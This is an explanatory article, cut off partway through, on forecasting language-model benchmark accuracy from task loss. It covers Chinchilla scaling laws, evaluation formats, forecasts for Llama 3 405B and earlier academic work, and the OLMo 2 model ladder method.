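# Predicting a language model's benchmark accuracy from its task loss

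## What is predicted, and why loss comes first

Benchmark prediction means estimating how well a large language model will score on a standard test before anyone has trained it. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until real text gets high probabilities. Large training runs are too expensive to repeat, so developers try out data and designs on small models and extrapolate. Extrapolation works best for loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is harder for accuracy, the percentage of test questions a model gets right, which developers usually use to compare finished models.

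In two-step prediction, step 1 uses the model's size and the amount of training text to estimate its loss on the test's correct answers. Step 2 converts that loss into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* to predict the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models from sixteen small models.

### Size, data and loss

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The amount of training text, D, is counted in tokens, the words or word fragments that a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) excluded embeddings from N because the trends were cleaner without them. Embeddings are the tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors. Bhagia's team also excludes embeddings from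 N.

N and D together give the computing cost. Running one token through the network takes roughly N multiplications and N additions, so 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many again. That makes 6N operations per token, and for the whole run

C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 3.95 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. This estimate leaves out the embeddings and the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once.

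The standard loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over all tokens. A token has a loss of 0 nats if the model gave it a probability of 1, and 1.39 nats if the model gave it a probability of 1/4.

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, since one that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes (a byte is one letter of plain English). *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

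bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats per token) / ln 2.

A loss of 2.77 nats per token is 4 bits per token, or 1 bit per byte if tokens average four bytes. Bhagia and colleagues say that using bits per byte reduces the tokenizer's influence. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the measure as independent of tokenization, which is a little too strong. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) gives a counterexample in which one tokenization method gets better bits per byte than another even when the models are untrained. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, so if the vocabularies are the same size, the tokenizer that needs fewer tokens gets lower bits per byte. This problem does not arise among models that share a tokenizer.

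Task loss is this same quantity measured on a benchmark's correct answers alone.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The formula they fitted to the losses takes its name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they then trained to test their conclusions:

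L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to limited training text, and it shrinks as D grows. The constants A, B, α, β and E come from the fit. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) identifies it with the entropy of the target text, the inherent unpredictability of language. Many sentences can continue in several ways, and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. In practice, E is estimated by extrapolating from finite models to infinite N and D, and its value depends on the fit.

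How much it depends became clear when Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got

L(N, D) = 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366 + 1.82,

where the original had an E of 1.69 and a data exponent β of 0.285. One of the original paper's lead authors traced the discrepancy to an optimizer that had stopped too early. Rounding added to the trouble: the paper printed β as 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Anyone who extrapolates with a power law is exposed to this sort of thing, because a small slip in an exponent grows with the distance.

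With the refitted constants, the law predicts a loss of 0.63 + 0.64 + 1.82 = 3.08 nats per token (the terms are rounded) for a model with 200 million parameters trained on 4 billion tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the sum is 0.08 + 0.08 + 1.82 = 1.97. Multiplying both size and data by 350 removes almost nine tenths of the reducible loss, the part above E, and most of the remaining loss is irreducible.

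### Compute-optimal training and over-training

A developer with a fixed budget C can buy a larger model or more training text. Training is compute-optimal when the split between N and D gives the lowest possible loss for that budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra: replace D in the law by C/(6N), differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero. At the optimum αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so a slightly larger model and slightly more text would lower the loss equally. The best ratio of tokens to parameters then varies with compute as

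D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β)).

If α and β are about equal, the exponent is near zero and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is about the same at every scale. The refitted constants give a ratio of around 20, which Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla. The team's own faulty fit had implied about 70.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Running a model also costs money, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Developers therefore over-train, which means training a smaller model on far more text than the optimum. One example is LLaMA-2 7B, with 290 tokens per parameter (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*). By the refitted law, a 7-billion-parameter model at that ratio reaches a loss of about 2.06. At 20 tokens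 per parameter, the same compute would train a model of about 27 billion parameters to a loss of 2.04. The smaller model has a slightly higher loss but costs about a quarter as much to run. Since C alone does not determine the loss, it is better to start a forecast for an over-trained model from N and D separately.

### One question in two formats

HellaSwag is a benchmark of common sense in which a model reads a short scene and picks the right ending from four options. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had a language model write the wrong endings and kept those that a second model had trouble telling from the real one. Random guessing scores 25%, and people score 95.6%.

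In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. The text stops at "She". In the wrong endings, she rinses the bucket and blow-dries the dog's head, hoses the dog to keep the soap off it, or gets into a tub with it. Developers can give a model this item in two formats.

| | Ranked classification | Multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The scene, up to "She" | The scene, an instruction to choose the best continuation, all four endings with letters, and "Answer:" |
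| What gets a score | Each ending in turn, as a continuation of the scene | The letters A, B, C and D |
| The model's answer | The ending with the lowest loss for its length | The most probable letter |
| Correct answer | **gets the dog wet, then it runs away again** | C |

Task loss is computed only on the words in bold. The model receives the scene as context, but its predictions of the scene's words do not count toward the loss, and the three wrong endings are not used.

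Ranked classification needs the correction for length because each extra token multiplies an ending's probability by a number below one, so short endings would otherwise win too often. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation standard from the Allen Institute for AI, compared four ways of handling this on 15 models. For HellaSwag, dividing by the number of characters gave the best score on all 15. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the best method was to compare each answer's probability with and without the question in front of it.

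The choice of format can change a score greatly. Llama3-70B got 93.7% on ARC-Challenge in multiple-choice format and 69.0% in ranked classification. The eight weakest of the 15 models, however, scored close to chance in multiple-choice format and above chance in ranked classification. Gu and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model during training on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Its multiple-choice score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then rose past the ranked-classification score, which had been informative from early on. The model seems to have learned the lettered format at that point, long after it had learned some of the subject matter.

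The accuracy of small models is therefore informative only when they are tested with ranked classification, and Bhagia's team forecasts accuracy in that format. Developers often report a large model's score in a different format.

### Why accuracy can stand still while loss falls

Even in ranked classification, accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first. In an invented example, five models of increasing size take a test of 100 questions with four options each. All five give the right option the highest probability on 25 questions. On each of the other 75, the smallest model gives a wrong option the highest probability. For simplicity, the options are equally long, their probabilities add up to one, and all 75 questions follow the same pattern. The table shows one of these 75 questions for each model.

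| Model | Probability of right option | Probability of tempting option | Loss on right option (nats) | Accuracy on whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.30 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 1.61 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 1.20 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 100% |

Loss is predicted first because it gives a usable signal in models too small for their accuracy to give one. A developer who plotted only the accuracy of the first four models would have seen a flat line at chance and had no reason to expect anything different from the fifth, even though the loss was falling the whole time.

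Accuracy on real tests rises less abruptly, because models start to answer different questions correctly at different sizes. Bhagia and colleagues plotted their small models' accuracy against task loss and found that, for each benchmark, the points fell close to a single S-shaped curve, with chance accuracy at the high-loss end and a ceiling at the low-loss end. Step 2 fits that curve. Step 1 uses the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann's team had established for ordinary text. Bhagia and colleagues assumed that the formula also describes the loss on benchmark answers, and they checked this by measuring how closely it fitted their small models.

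Neither step is guaranteed to work. Step 2 needs at least some small models to score above chance, because otherwise there is no curve to fit. For this reason, the team could not forecast multiple-choice accuracy from its small models. Task loss also ignores how a model divides probability among the wrong options. If model 4 in the table had spread its remaining 0.62 of probability evenly over the three wrong options, it would have answered correctly with the same loss.

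### What counts as an error

Suppose developers forecast the accuracy of a large model, called the target model, and it turns out to have a task loss of 0.80 and an accuracy of 80%.

| | Predicted | Measured | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: loss from N and D | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.5% |
| Step 2: accuracy from the measured loss | 81% | 80% | 1 point | 1.25% |
| Chained: accuracy from the predicted loss | 76% | 80% | 4 points | 5% |

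Absolute error is the difference between the predicted and measured values, in percentage points for accuracy. Relative error is that difference divided by the measured value. If developers predict 76% accuracy and measure 80%, the absolute error is 4 points and the relative error is 5%. The same 4-point difference would give a relative error of 10% if the measured accuracy were 40%. It would give 20% if the developers had instead predicted the share of wrong answers, because they would have predicted 24% and measured 20%.

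Only the chained error describes a real forecast, because the step-2 error is calculated from the model's measured loss, which is not available before training. The chained error can be smaller than the step-2 error when the mistakes in the two steps offset each other. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references, Bhagia and colleagues had a relative error of 23.7% in step 2 and 8.9% for the whole chain.

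All the errors in the table are prediction errors, measured on a model not used in the fit. Fitting error, the gap between the curve and the small models used to fit it, is usually much smaller. A low fitting error is weak evidence that the curve will be accurate for a model trained with hundreds of times more compute.

A 1% error in predicting Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 amounts to about an eighth of the part that training can change, because 1.82 of that loss is irreducible. Its effect on accuracy depends on the slope of the step-2 curve. On the HellaSwag curve that Bhagia's team fitted, a change of 0.01 in task loss moves accuracy by about 2.3 points in the steep middle and by half a point near 95% accuracy.

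Published results differ in which of these measures they use, so a forecast "within 2%" could refer to any of them. Gadre and colleagues report relative errors, some for a loss and some for an average share of wrong answers. Bhagia and colleagues report errors in accuracy points in their abstract and as relative percentages on their charts.

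## The first forecasts: benchmark averages and Llama 3

Before Bhagia's team, three groups published forecasts between March and October 2024 that used a loss to predict benchmark scores. Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over 17 tests. Chen, Huang and colleagues predicted scores on six tests separately in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (2024). Meta predicted the score of its largest model, Llama 3 405B, on a single test and described the method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta used task loss, while the other two groups used pretraining loss, measured on ordinary text held out from training.

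### An average over 17 tests

Gadre's group trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public datasets. C4 and RefinedWeb contain filtered web pages, and RedPajama also contains code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Developers often over-train small models, so the group wanted a formula that would hold for different ratios of tokens to parameters, and varied this ratio, M = D/N, from 5 to 640.

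For step 1 the group rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of C and M. From C = 6ND and D = MN it follows that N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). If the exponents α and β are equal, substituting these gives

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η),

where η = α/2. As M grows, the model-size term (with a) rises and the data term (with b) shrinks. Since M appears only inside the brackets, over-training should shift the loss without changing how quickly it falls with compute. The measured losses followed this pattern from M = 20 upwards, but at M = 5 they left the trend.

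Step 2 turns the loss on held-out C4 text into Err, the share of wrong answers averaged over the tests:

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL).

At very high loss, the last term is close to zero, so the error is close to ε. As the loss falls, the error drops at an increasing rate. The group fitted ε, k and γ separately for each training dataset, because a model with a lower loss on C4 did not always make fewer mistakes than a model trained on different data.

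The group chose 17 tests from a collection of 46, keeping those on which at least one of its models with 154 million parameters scored ten points or more above chance. These included HellaSwag, ARC-Easy (simpler science questions than those in ARC-Challenge) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), but not MMLU. The choice made little difference. With all 46 tests, the forecast for the largest model was off by less than 3%, and it stayed fairly stable when the group discarded 40 of them. This is partly to be expected, since a test on which every model guesses adds the same constant to every average.

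For models trained on RedPajama, the fitted formulas were

L = 1.84 + (212·M^0.136 + 367·M^(−0.136))·C^(−0.136)

Err = 0.857 − 2.21·e^(−0.715L).

One target had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, so M = 20 and C ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹. The formulas give a loss of 2.46 nats per token and an error of 0.476, or an average accuracy of about 52%. The forecast's relative error was 0.05%, or about 0.02 percentage points.

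The error was this small partly by luck. The predicted loss was off by 0.7%, or 0.017 nats, which on this curve shifts the predicted accuracy by about half a point. The step-2 curve must have been off by about as much in the other direction. The group's other forecasts better show how accurate the method is. For target models of the same size, the relative error was 0.14% when they were trained on C4 and 2.94% when they were trained on RefinedWeb. For a 1.4-billion-parameter target model, heavily over-trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama, it was 3.6%, or a little under two points of accuracy.

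The accuracy of the loss forecast for this over-trained model also depended on the evaluation text. The forecast was within 0.7% of the actual loss on C4 but 15.4% too high on held-out text from RedPajama itself. The group suspected that the model's long training had included near-copies of that text.

The formulas are also unreliable far outside the range of the fit. In the formulas, the loss cannot fall below 1.84, so they imply that even an infinitely large model trained on RedPajama would get 26% of the answers wrong. That limit comes from the shape of the curve, not from any evidence about such models.

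The forecasts needed about a twentieth of the targets' compute, most of it for training one model. Step 1 needed only five small models, with at most 411 million parameters, which took about 100 GPU hours to train. For step 2 the group added a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which brought the total to about 1,000 GPU hours, compared with 17,000 for the 6.9-billion-parameter target. Without the added model, the relative error for the RedPajama target rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, or about five percentage points of accuracy. These totals exclude the 435 small models the group trained beforehand to find good settings.

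The same procedure was much less accurate on individual tests. The table shows the relative error in the predicted share of wrong answers for the 6.9-billion-parameter targets.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

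If a model gets 40% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a relative error of 80% is 32 percentage points. Including a larger model in the fit did not reliably help. Adding the 1.4-billion-parameter model improved the forecast of the average on all three datasets, but with RefinedWeb it raised the relative error on HellaSwag from 6.5% to 82%. When three constants are fitted to only six models, errors like this can easily happen by chance.

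Individual benchmarks also follow differently shaped curves. As loss falls, the error on ARC-Easy falls smoothly, the error on a test of computer-science algorithms changes abruptly, and the error on MathQA stays near chance. Averaging smooths out the abrupt changes and lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. A developer can use the average to rank planned runs. For nine of the larger models, the predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of 0.88. The average does not predict the score on a particular benchmark, and Gadre and colleagues left that problem to later work.

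### Six tests, one at a time

Chen and colleagues took up the single tests. They named their method FLP, for "FLOPs to Loss to Performance" (FLOPs are the arithmetic operations that C counts). They trained twelve small models on RedPajama, from 43 million to 3 billion parameters, at about 180 tokens per parameter. The targets had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The two steps were a power law and a straight line:

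L(C) = (C/c)^(−α)

P(L) = w₀ + w₁L,

where P is the score on one test and c, α, w₀ and w₁ come from the fit. This power law has no irreducible loss, so it eventually approaches zero, and the straight line has neither a floor at chance nor a ceiling at 100%. Both are reasonable only over short distances. The group also tried a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, for step 2, but it predicted less well.

FLP's new idea was to get more data for step 2 from the same training runs. On most of the tests, models needed more than 5 × 10²⁰ operations to beat chance, so finished models alone gave only three usable points per test. But earlier studies had found that models with the same pretraining loss get similar scores, whatever their size and length of training. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) later described this link as far from absolute. If it holds, a half-trained model is as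 useful for step 2 as a finished one. Chen's group therefore saved thirty checkpoints of each model during training and kept those whose loss had improved and whose score was at least five points above chance. Step 1 still used only the finished models, because a half-trained model has a higher loss than is normal for its compute.

Three of the six tests were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and RACE (reading comprehension). The other three required the model to write its answer: TriviaQA (trivia questions), BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and HumanEval (programming).

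On all six, the relative error was at most 5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and at most 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The group also fitted a power law directly from compute to score. This direct fit matched the small models better than the two-step method did, but predicted the large ones less accurately. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which used other models, found instead that direct fits extrapolated better, because errors in the first step of the two-step method grew in the second.

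Chen's experiment extrapolated over a short range of compute. Together, the twelve small models used 23% as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter target and 12% as much as the 13-billion-parameter target. All twelve still scored at chance on MMLU, so the group instead fitted step 2 to checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model and predicted the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy with an error of 3.5%. That forecast saved little compute, because it required a model trained with half as much as the target.

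### When the data mixture changes

FLP uses a single average loss, which is a problem when a developer compares mixtures of training data. If the developer replaces some general text with code, the loss on code falls and the loss on general text rises. The average may stay the same even though the model is now better at programming and worse at something else.

Chen's group therefore developed a second version, FLP-M, which predicts a separate loss for each of five kinds of text: mathematics, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and general web text. Let G be the compute spent on general text and K the compute spent on code. For each kind of text, the predicted loss is

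L = ((G + K)/c₀)^p₀ · (G/c₁)^p₁ · (K/c₂)^p₂,

with its own fitted constants. (If K is exactly zero, the last factor has no sensible value, although the group's mixtures included one without code.) Across all kinds of text, the average error of this formula was 1.4%, against 2.9% for one that used only total compute. For step 2 the group trained a tiny neural network, with three hidden units, to turn the five losses into a score.

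The small models came in six sizes, from 120 million to 1 billion parameters, with 0 to 50% code in their training data. The group added one model with 3 billion parameters and 30% code. The group then predicted the scores of 3-billion-parameter models with other shares of code, and of a 7-billion-parameter model with 30% code. On most tests the forecasts were within 10%, and they were more accurate than forecasts from the average loss.

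TriviaQA was the exception, with errors of 20 to 30%. Scores on it rose from below 12 to above 28 as models grew from under 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. The group had no models between those sizes and recommended training some.

Splitting up the loss helps only if the mixture varies across models. When all the small models had the same mixture, their five losses rose and fell together, and FLP-M predicted worse than plain FLP. Step 1 then had to predict five losses accurately, and the network could overfit to five nearly identical inputs. Even with varied mixtures, using a linear function of the five losses in step 2 gave a smaller error than the network on BBH and HumanEval.

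### Llama 3 405B

Meta had to extrapolate much further. Training Llama 3 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while the small runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²². Even the largest small run used 1/3,800 of the compute of the 405B model.

At each small compute budget, Meta trained models of several sizes and fitted a parabola to their losses to find the compute-optimal size. The forecast used only these compute-optimal models. Llama 3 405B would also be close to compute-optimal, so its compute budget determined its size and amount of training text, and the forecast needed no other input.

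In step 1, Meta measured the small models' task loss on ARC-Challenge, normalised for length, and fitted a straight line to the loss against the logarithm of compute. It extended the line to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to predict the target model's task loss. In step 2, Meta converted this loss into a predicted accuracy, using a sigmoid fitted to the small models and the Llama 2 models, its previous generation of finished models.

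The forecast was slightly too low. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows the gap on a chart and calls the method "quite accurate", without giving the error in percentage points. The result is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but it is one forecast of one benchmark, which may have been easy to forecast. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the much smaller Llama3-70B already scored above 90% on it in multiple-choice format. If Meta used that format too, the target was near the top of the sigmoid, where even a fairly large error in the predicted loss hardly changes the predicted accuracy.

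The Llama 2 models had different training data and a different tokenizer from Llama 3. Normalising for length removes much of the tokenizer's effect, but to handle the difference in data, Meta had to assume that old and new models with the same task loss would have the same accuracy. Gadre's group could not assume this and fitted a separate curve for each dataset, but it used loss on web text as the input. Task loss is closer to what the test measures, so a change of training data should change the curve less.

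### Why the sigmoid needs stronger models

A sigmoid has four constants: the floor, the height of the rise, the loss at which the rise is halfway complete, and the steepness of the rise. Models that score at chance all lie on the floor, so they determine its level but provide almost no information about where the rise begins or how steep it is.

In an invented example, two equally steep sigmoids rise from 25% to 95%, but one has its midpoint at a task loss of 1.0 and the other at 0.8.

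| Task loss | Accuracy with midpoint at 1.0 | Accuracy with midpoint at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1.3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1.2 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 0.9 | 91.7% | 28.3% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a guessing model's score by about 1.4 points. A developer whose small models all have losses of 1.2 or more therefore cannot tell which curve is right. If step 1 predicts a loss of 0.9 for the target, the forecast accuracy could be 92% or 28%, depending on the curve.

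The Llama 2 models gave Meta data points in the range where accuracy rises. They also shortened the extrapolation in step 2, so the factor of 3,800 applies only to step 1. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, or 1/45 of the compute for Llama 3 405B.

Chen and colleagues tried Meta's method on their own small models, without any stronger ones, and it failed to predict their targets. They attributed the failure to having fewer data points and less compute.

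Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, used finished models for the same reason as Meta, but they wanted the forecast in order to measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters. They estimated how large a model in their own reference series would have to be to match a given model's score, then divided that size by the given model's actual size. They called this ratio capability density and found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three months.

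The small models in the reference series had between 5 million and 800 million parameters. Xiao's group tested them on MMLU, BBH and three tests of mathematics and programming, and most did no better than random guessing. The group could still use them for step 1, with a Chinchilla-type formula that left out the irreducible loss. For step 2, it used finished models from the MiniCPM-3 family and their checkpoints, with half a billion to tens of billions of parameters. These models had the same vocabulary as the small ones but different training data.

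The group also had OpenAI's GPT-4o write out the reasoning for every question, and measured the loss on the reasoning and final answer together instead of on the answer alone. Measuring the loss only on the text of the correct option would have ignored the other options, and the loss on the answer's letter alone was too unstable.

To check the sigmoid, Xiao and colleagues fitted it to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions. The predictions were close, but they used the two models' measured losses, so they tested only step 2. Calculating density also runs the forecast backwards, from score to loss to size. Where the sigmoid is flat, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in loss and an even larger one in size. Density is therefore least certain for models that score near chance or near the ceiling.

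### How far each forecast reached

For each forecast, the table gives the compute of the largest model used in each step, as a share of the target model's compute. The errors for Gadre and colleagues are relative to the share of wrong answers, and those for Chen and colleagues are relative to the score.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Largest model in step 1 | Largest model in step 2 | Relative error |
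|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Average of 17 tests | 0.4% | 4% | 0.05% |
| Gadre and colleagues, 1.4 billion, over-trained | Average of 17 tests | 0.3% | 3% | 3.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, 7 billion | Six tests separately | 19% | 19% | Up to 5% |
| Chen and colleagues, 13 billion | Six tests separately | 10% | 10% | Up to 10% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 405 billion | ARC-Challenge | 0.03% | 2% | Slightly too low |

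Both academic groups predicted HellaSwag accuracy for a model of about 7 billion parameters trained on RedPajama. Gadre's group missed by 26% and Chen's by at most 5%. The difference doesn't show that Chen's formulas are better, because Chen's group also had a model almost five times closer to its target, many more data points for step 2, and a measure of error that is more lenient if the model got most questions right.

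Step 2 took the most compute when the extrapolation was long. Gadre's group and Meta could both predict loss from models trained with less than half a percent of the target's compute, but to convert loss into accuracy they needed a model trained with at least 2%. Meta already had one from an earlier generation. A developer without such a model has to train one specially, or test the small models in a format in which they beat chance, as Bhagia's team did.

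## The OLMo 2 model ladder, step by step

Bhagia and colleagues wanted to predict scores on single benchmarks from training runs that use little compute. Gadre's group had predicted an average across benchmarks, and Chen's group had needed a model trained with at least a tenth of the target's compute. Bhagia's team used a model ladder, a fixed set of small models that share the target's training data and general design but differ in size and length of training. They fitted both steps of the prediction to the ladder alone, without using stronger models from an earlier generation.

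### The two targets

The target models, 7B and 13B, have about 7 and 13 billion parameters and belong to OLMo 2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page, the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints are open, so an outsider could train the same ladder on the same text.

Ai2 trained the models in two stages, a long one on a general mixture of text and a short one on selected data. The forecasts are for the end of the first stage, so they are not forecasts of the released models' scores.

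The 7B model needed a little more training before it could serve as a target. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and lowering it towards the end of a run reduces the loss considerably. Ai2 had planned to lower it gradually to 10% of its peak over 5 trillion tokens, but stopped the 7B model's first stage at 3.9 trillion. The ladder models all complete their schedules, so a forecast based on them would have overestimated the performance of the unfinished 7B model. The team therefore trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate to 10% of the peak, which brought the total to 3.95 trillion.

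### Sixteen small models

The ladder has models of four sizes. The team trained each size from scratch four times, on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the Chinchilla amount of text, which it took to be 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Layers | Width | Training tokens | Tokens per batch | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190M | 12 | 768 | 3.8, 7.6, 19 and 38 billion | 0.52 million | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
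| 370M | 16 | 1,024 | 7.4, 15, 37 and 74 billion | 0.79 million | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 760M | 16 | 1,536 | 15, 30, 76 and 152 billion | 1.31 million | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.3B | 16 | 2,048 | 26, 51, 128 and 256 billion | 1.57 million | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7B (target) | 32 | 4,096 | 3.95 trillion | 4.19 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 13B (target) | 40 | 5,120 | 5 trillion | 8.39 million | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The team chose the ladder's batch sizes and learning rates by extrapolating down from the 7B model's settings. The 13B model does not fit this pattern because its peak learning rate is three times the 7B model's.

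Varying the length of training lets the fit separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. If every model had 20 tokens per parameter, N and D would always grow together, and many combinations of a size term and a data term would match the losses equally well. These combinations would predict different losses for the 7B target, which has 573 tokens per parameter. The ladder stops at 200 tokens per parameter, so the forecast still extrapolates in this ratio, as well as to 5 times the parameters and 15 times the tokens of the largest ladder run.

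Training all sixteen models takes 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, which is 3.2% of the compute for the 7B target and 1.3% for the 13B target. The abstract gives the figure for both targets combined, which is just under 1%. A developer who wanted to forecast only the 7B model would still need the full 3.2%.

The four 1.3B runs, the largest in the ladder, use about 69% of its compute, because the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, and compute therefore grows with the square of N. When the team refitted the functions with fewer models, leaving out the larger sizes made the forecasts worse on most tests, while leaving out the longer runs made much less difference. A ladder with so few models that it used only 0.1% of the 7B target's compute had a relative error of about 12% on MMLU, compared with 1.3% for the full ladder. For a fixed compute budget, the team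 recommends larger models over longer training, although some runs should still go beyond 20 tokens per parameter.

The ladder has since become a standard tool in Ai2's training code. In OLMo-core's *model_ladder* documentation, the default is still 20 tokens per parameter, but the learning-rate schedule is now WSD-S. The rate stays level for most of a period, falls during the last tenth, and then goes back up for the next period. The model at the end of each fall is comparable to one from a finished run, so a single run can give data points for several durations. A run to 8 times the Chinchilla amount of data can replace separate runs to 1, 2, 4 and 8 times, which would together take almost twice as much compute.

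### The eight tests

All eight tests are multiple-choice.

| Test | Subject | Options | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 school and professional subjects | 4 | 14,042 |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene continues | 4 | 10,042 |
| ARC-Easy | School science, easier questions | Usually 4 | 2,376 |
| Social IQa | People's motives and reactions | 3 | 1,954 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 2 | 1,838 |
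| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 5 | 1,221 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, harder questions | Usually 4 | 1,172 |
| OpenBookQA | Applying elementary science facts | 4 | 500 |

Every prompt starts with five solved examples from the same test. The team uses ranked classification and averages task loss over the questions.

The team left out two other tests from the same collection, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and WinoGrande, because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise steadily with scale. A developer could apply this filter before training the target, but it means the eight tests are not a random sample of benchmarks.

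### Step 1: from size and data to task loss

Step 1 applies the Chinchilla formula to task loss. The team fits the formula's five constants, A, B, α, β and E, separately for each test, using the N, D and final task loss of each of the sixteen ladder models. Like Chen's group, the team uses only finished models here, because the high learning rate in the middle of a run inflates the loss.

The loss also fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next. The curve has five constants fitted to only sixteen points, so one noisy value could shift all of it. The team therefore averages the loss over each run's last five checkpoints.

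The fit compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so a 1% error counts equally at high and low loss. It minimises a Huber loss, which grows with the square of the gap between the logarithms up to a threshold and linearly beyond it, reducing the influence of outliers. The threshold is 0.001, which corresponds to an error of about 0.1%. The fitted curves have average errors of 0.2 to 1.2% on the ladder models, so most points are past the threshold and the fit comes close to minimising the average absolute gap.

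A standard optimiser, L-BFGS-B, searches for the constants, with A and B in logarithmic form and no constant allowed to be negative. The formula for L is convex in these variables, but the penalty is not necessarily convex, because it rises whether the prediction is too high or too low. The search could therefore get stuck in a false minimum, although Bhagia and colleagues state that the function is convex, which would rule this out. Repeating the search from several initial guesses and keeping the best result reduces this risk.

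### Step 2: from task loss to accuracy

Step 2 uses a sigmoid, as Meta did for Llama 3:

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness. If k is positive, a has to be negative, since accuracy falls as loss rises. Accuracy then approaches b at very low loss and a + b at very high loss.

Like Chen's group, the team also includes checkpoints from partway through training in this step. A high learning rate raises their loss and lowers their accuracy together, so they still lie close to the curve. The team saved a checkpoint every 200 steps in the two shorter runs of each size, every 500 steps in the runs with 5 times the Chinchilla amount of data, and every 1,000 steps in the longest runs. The sixteen runs produced about 1,550 checkpoints, and discarding the first tenth of each run leaves about 1,400 points.

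These 1,400 points contain much less information than 1,400 separate models would. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, and more than a third of the points come from the four 1.3B runs.

Before fitting the sigmoid by ordinary least squares, the team makes three adjustments:

- It drops the first 10% of each run, because the earliest checkpoints are very noisy.
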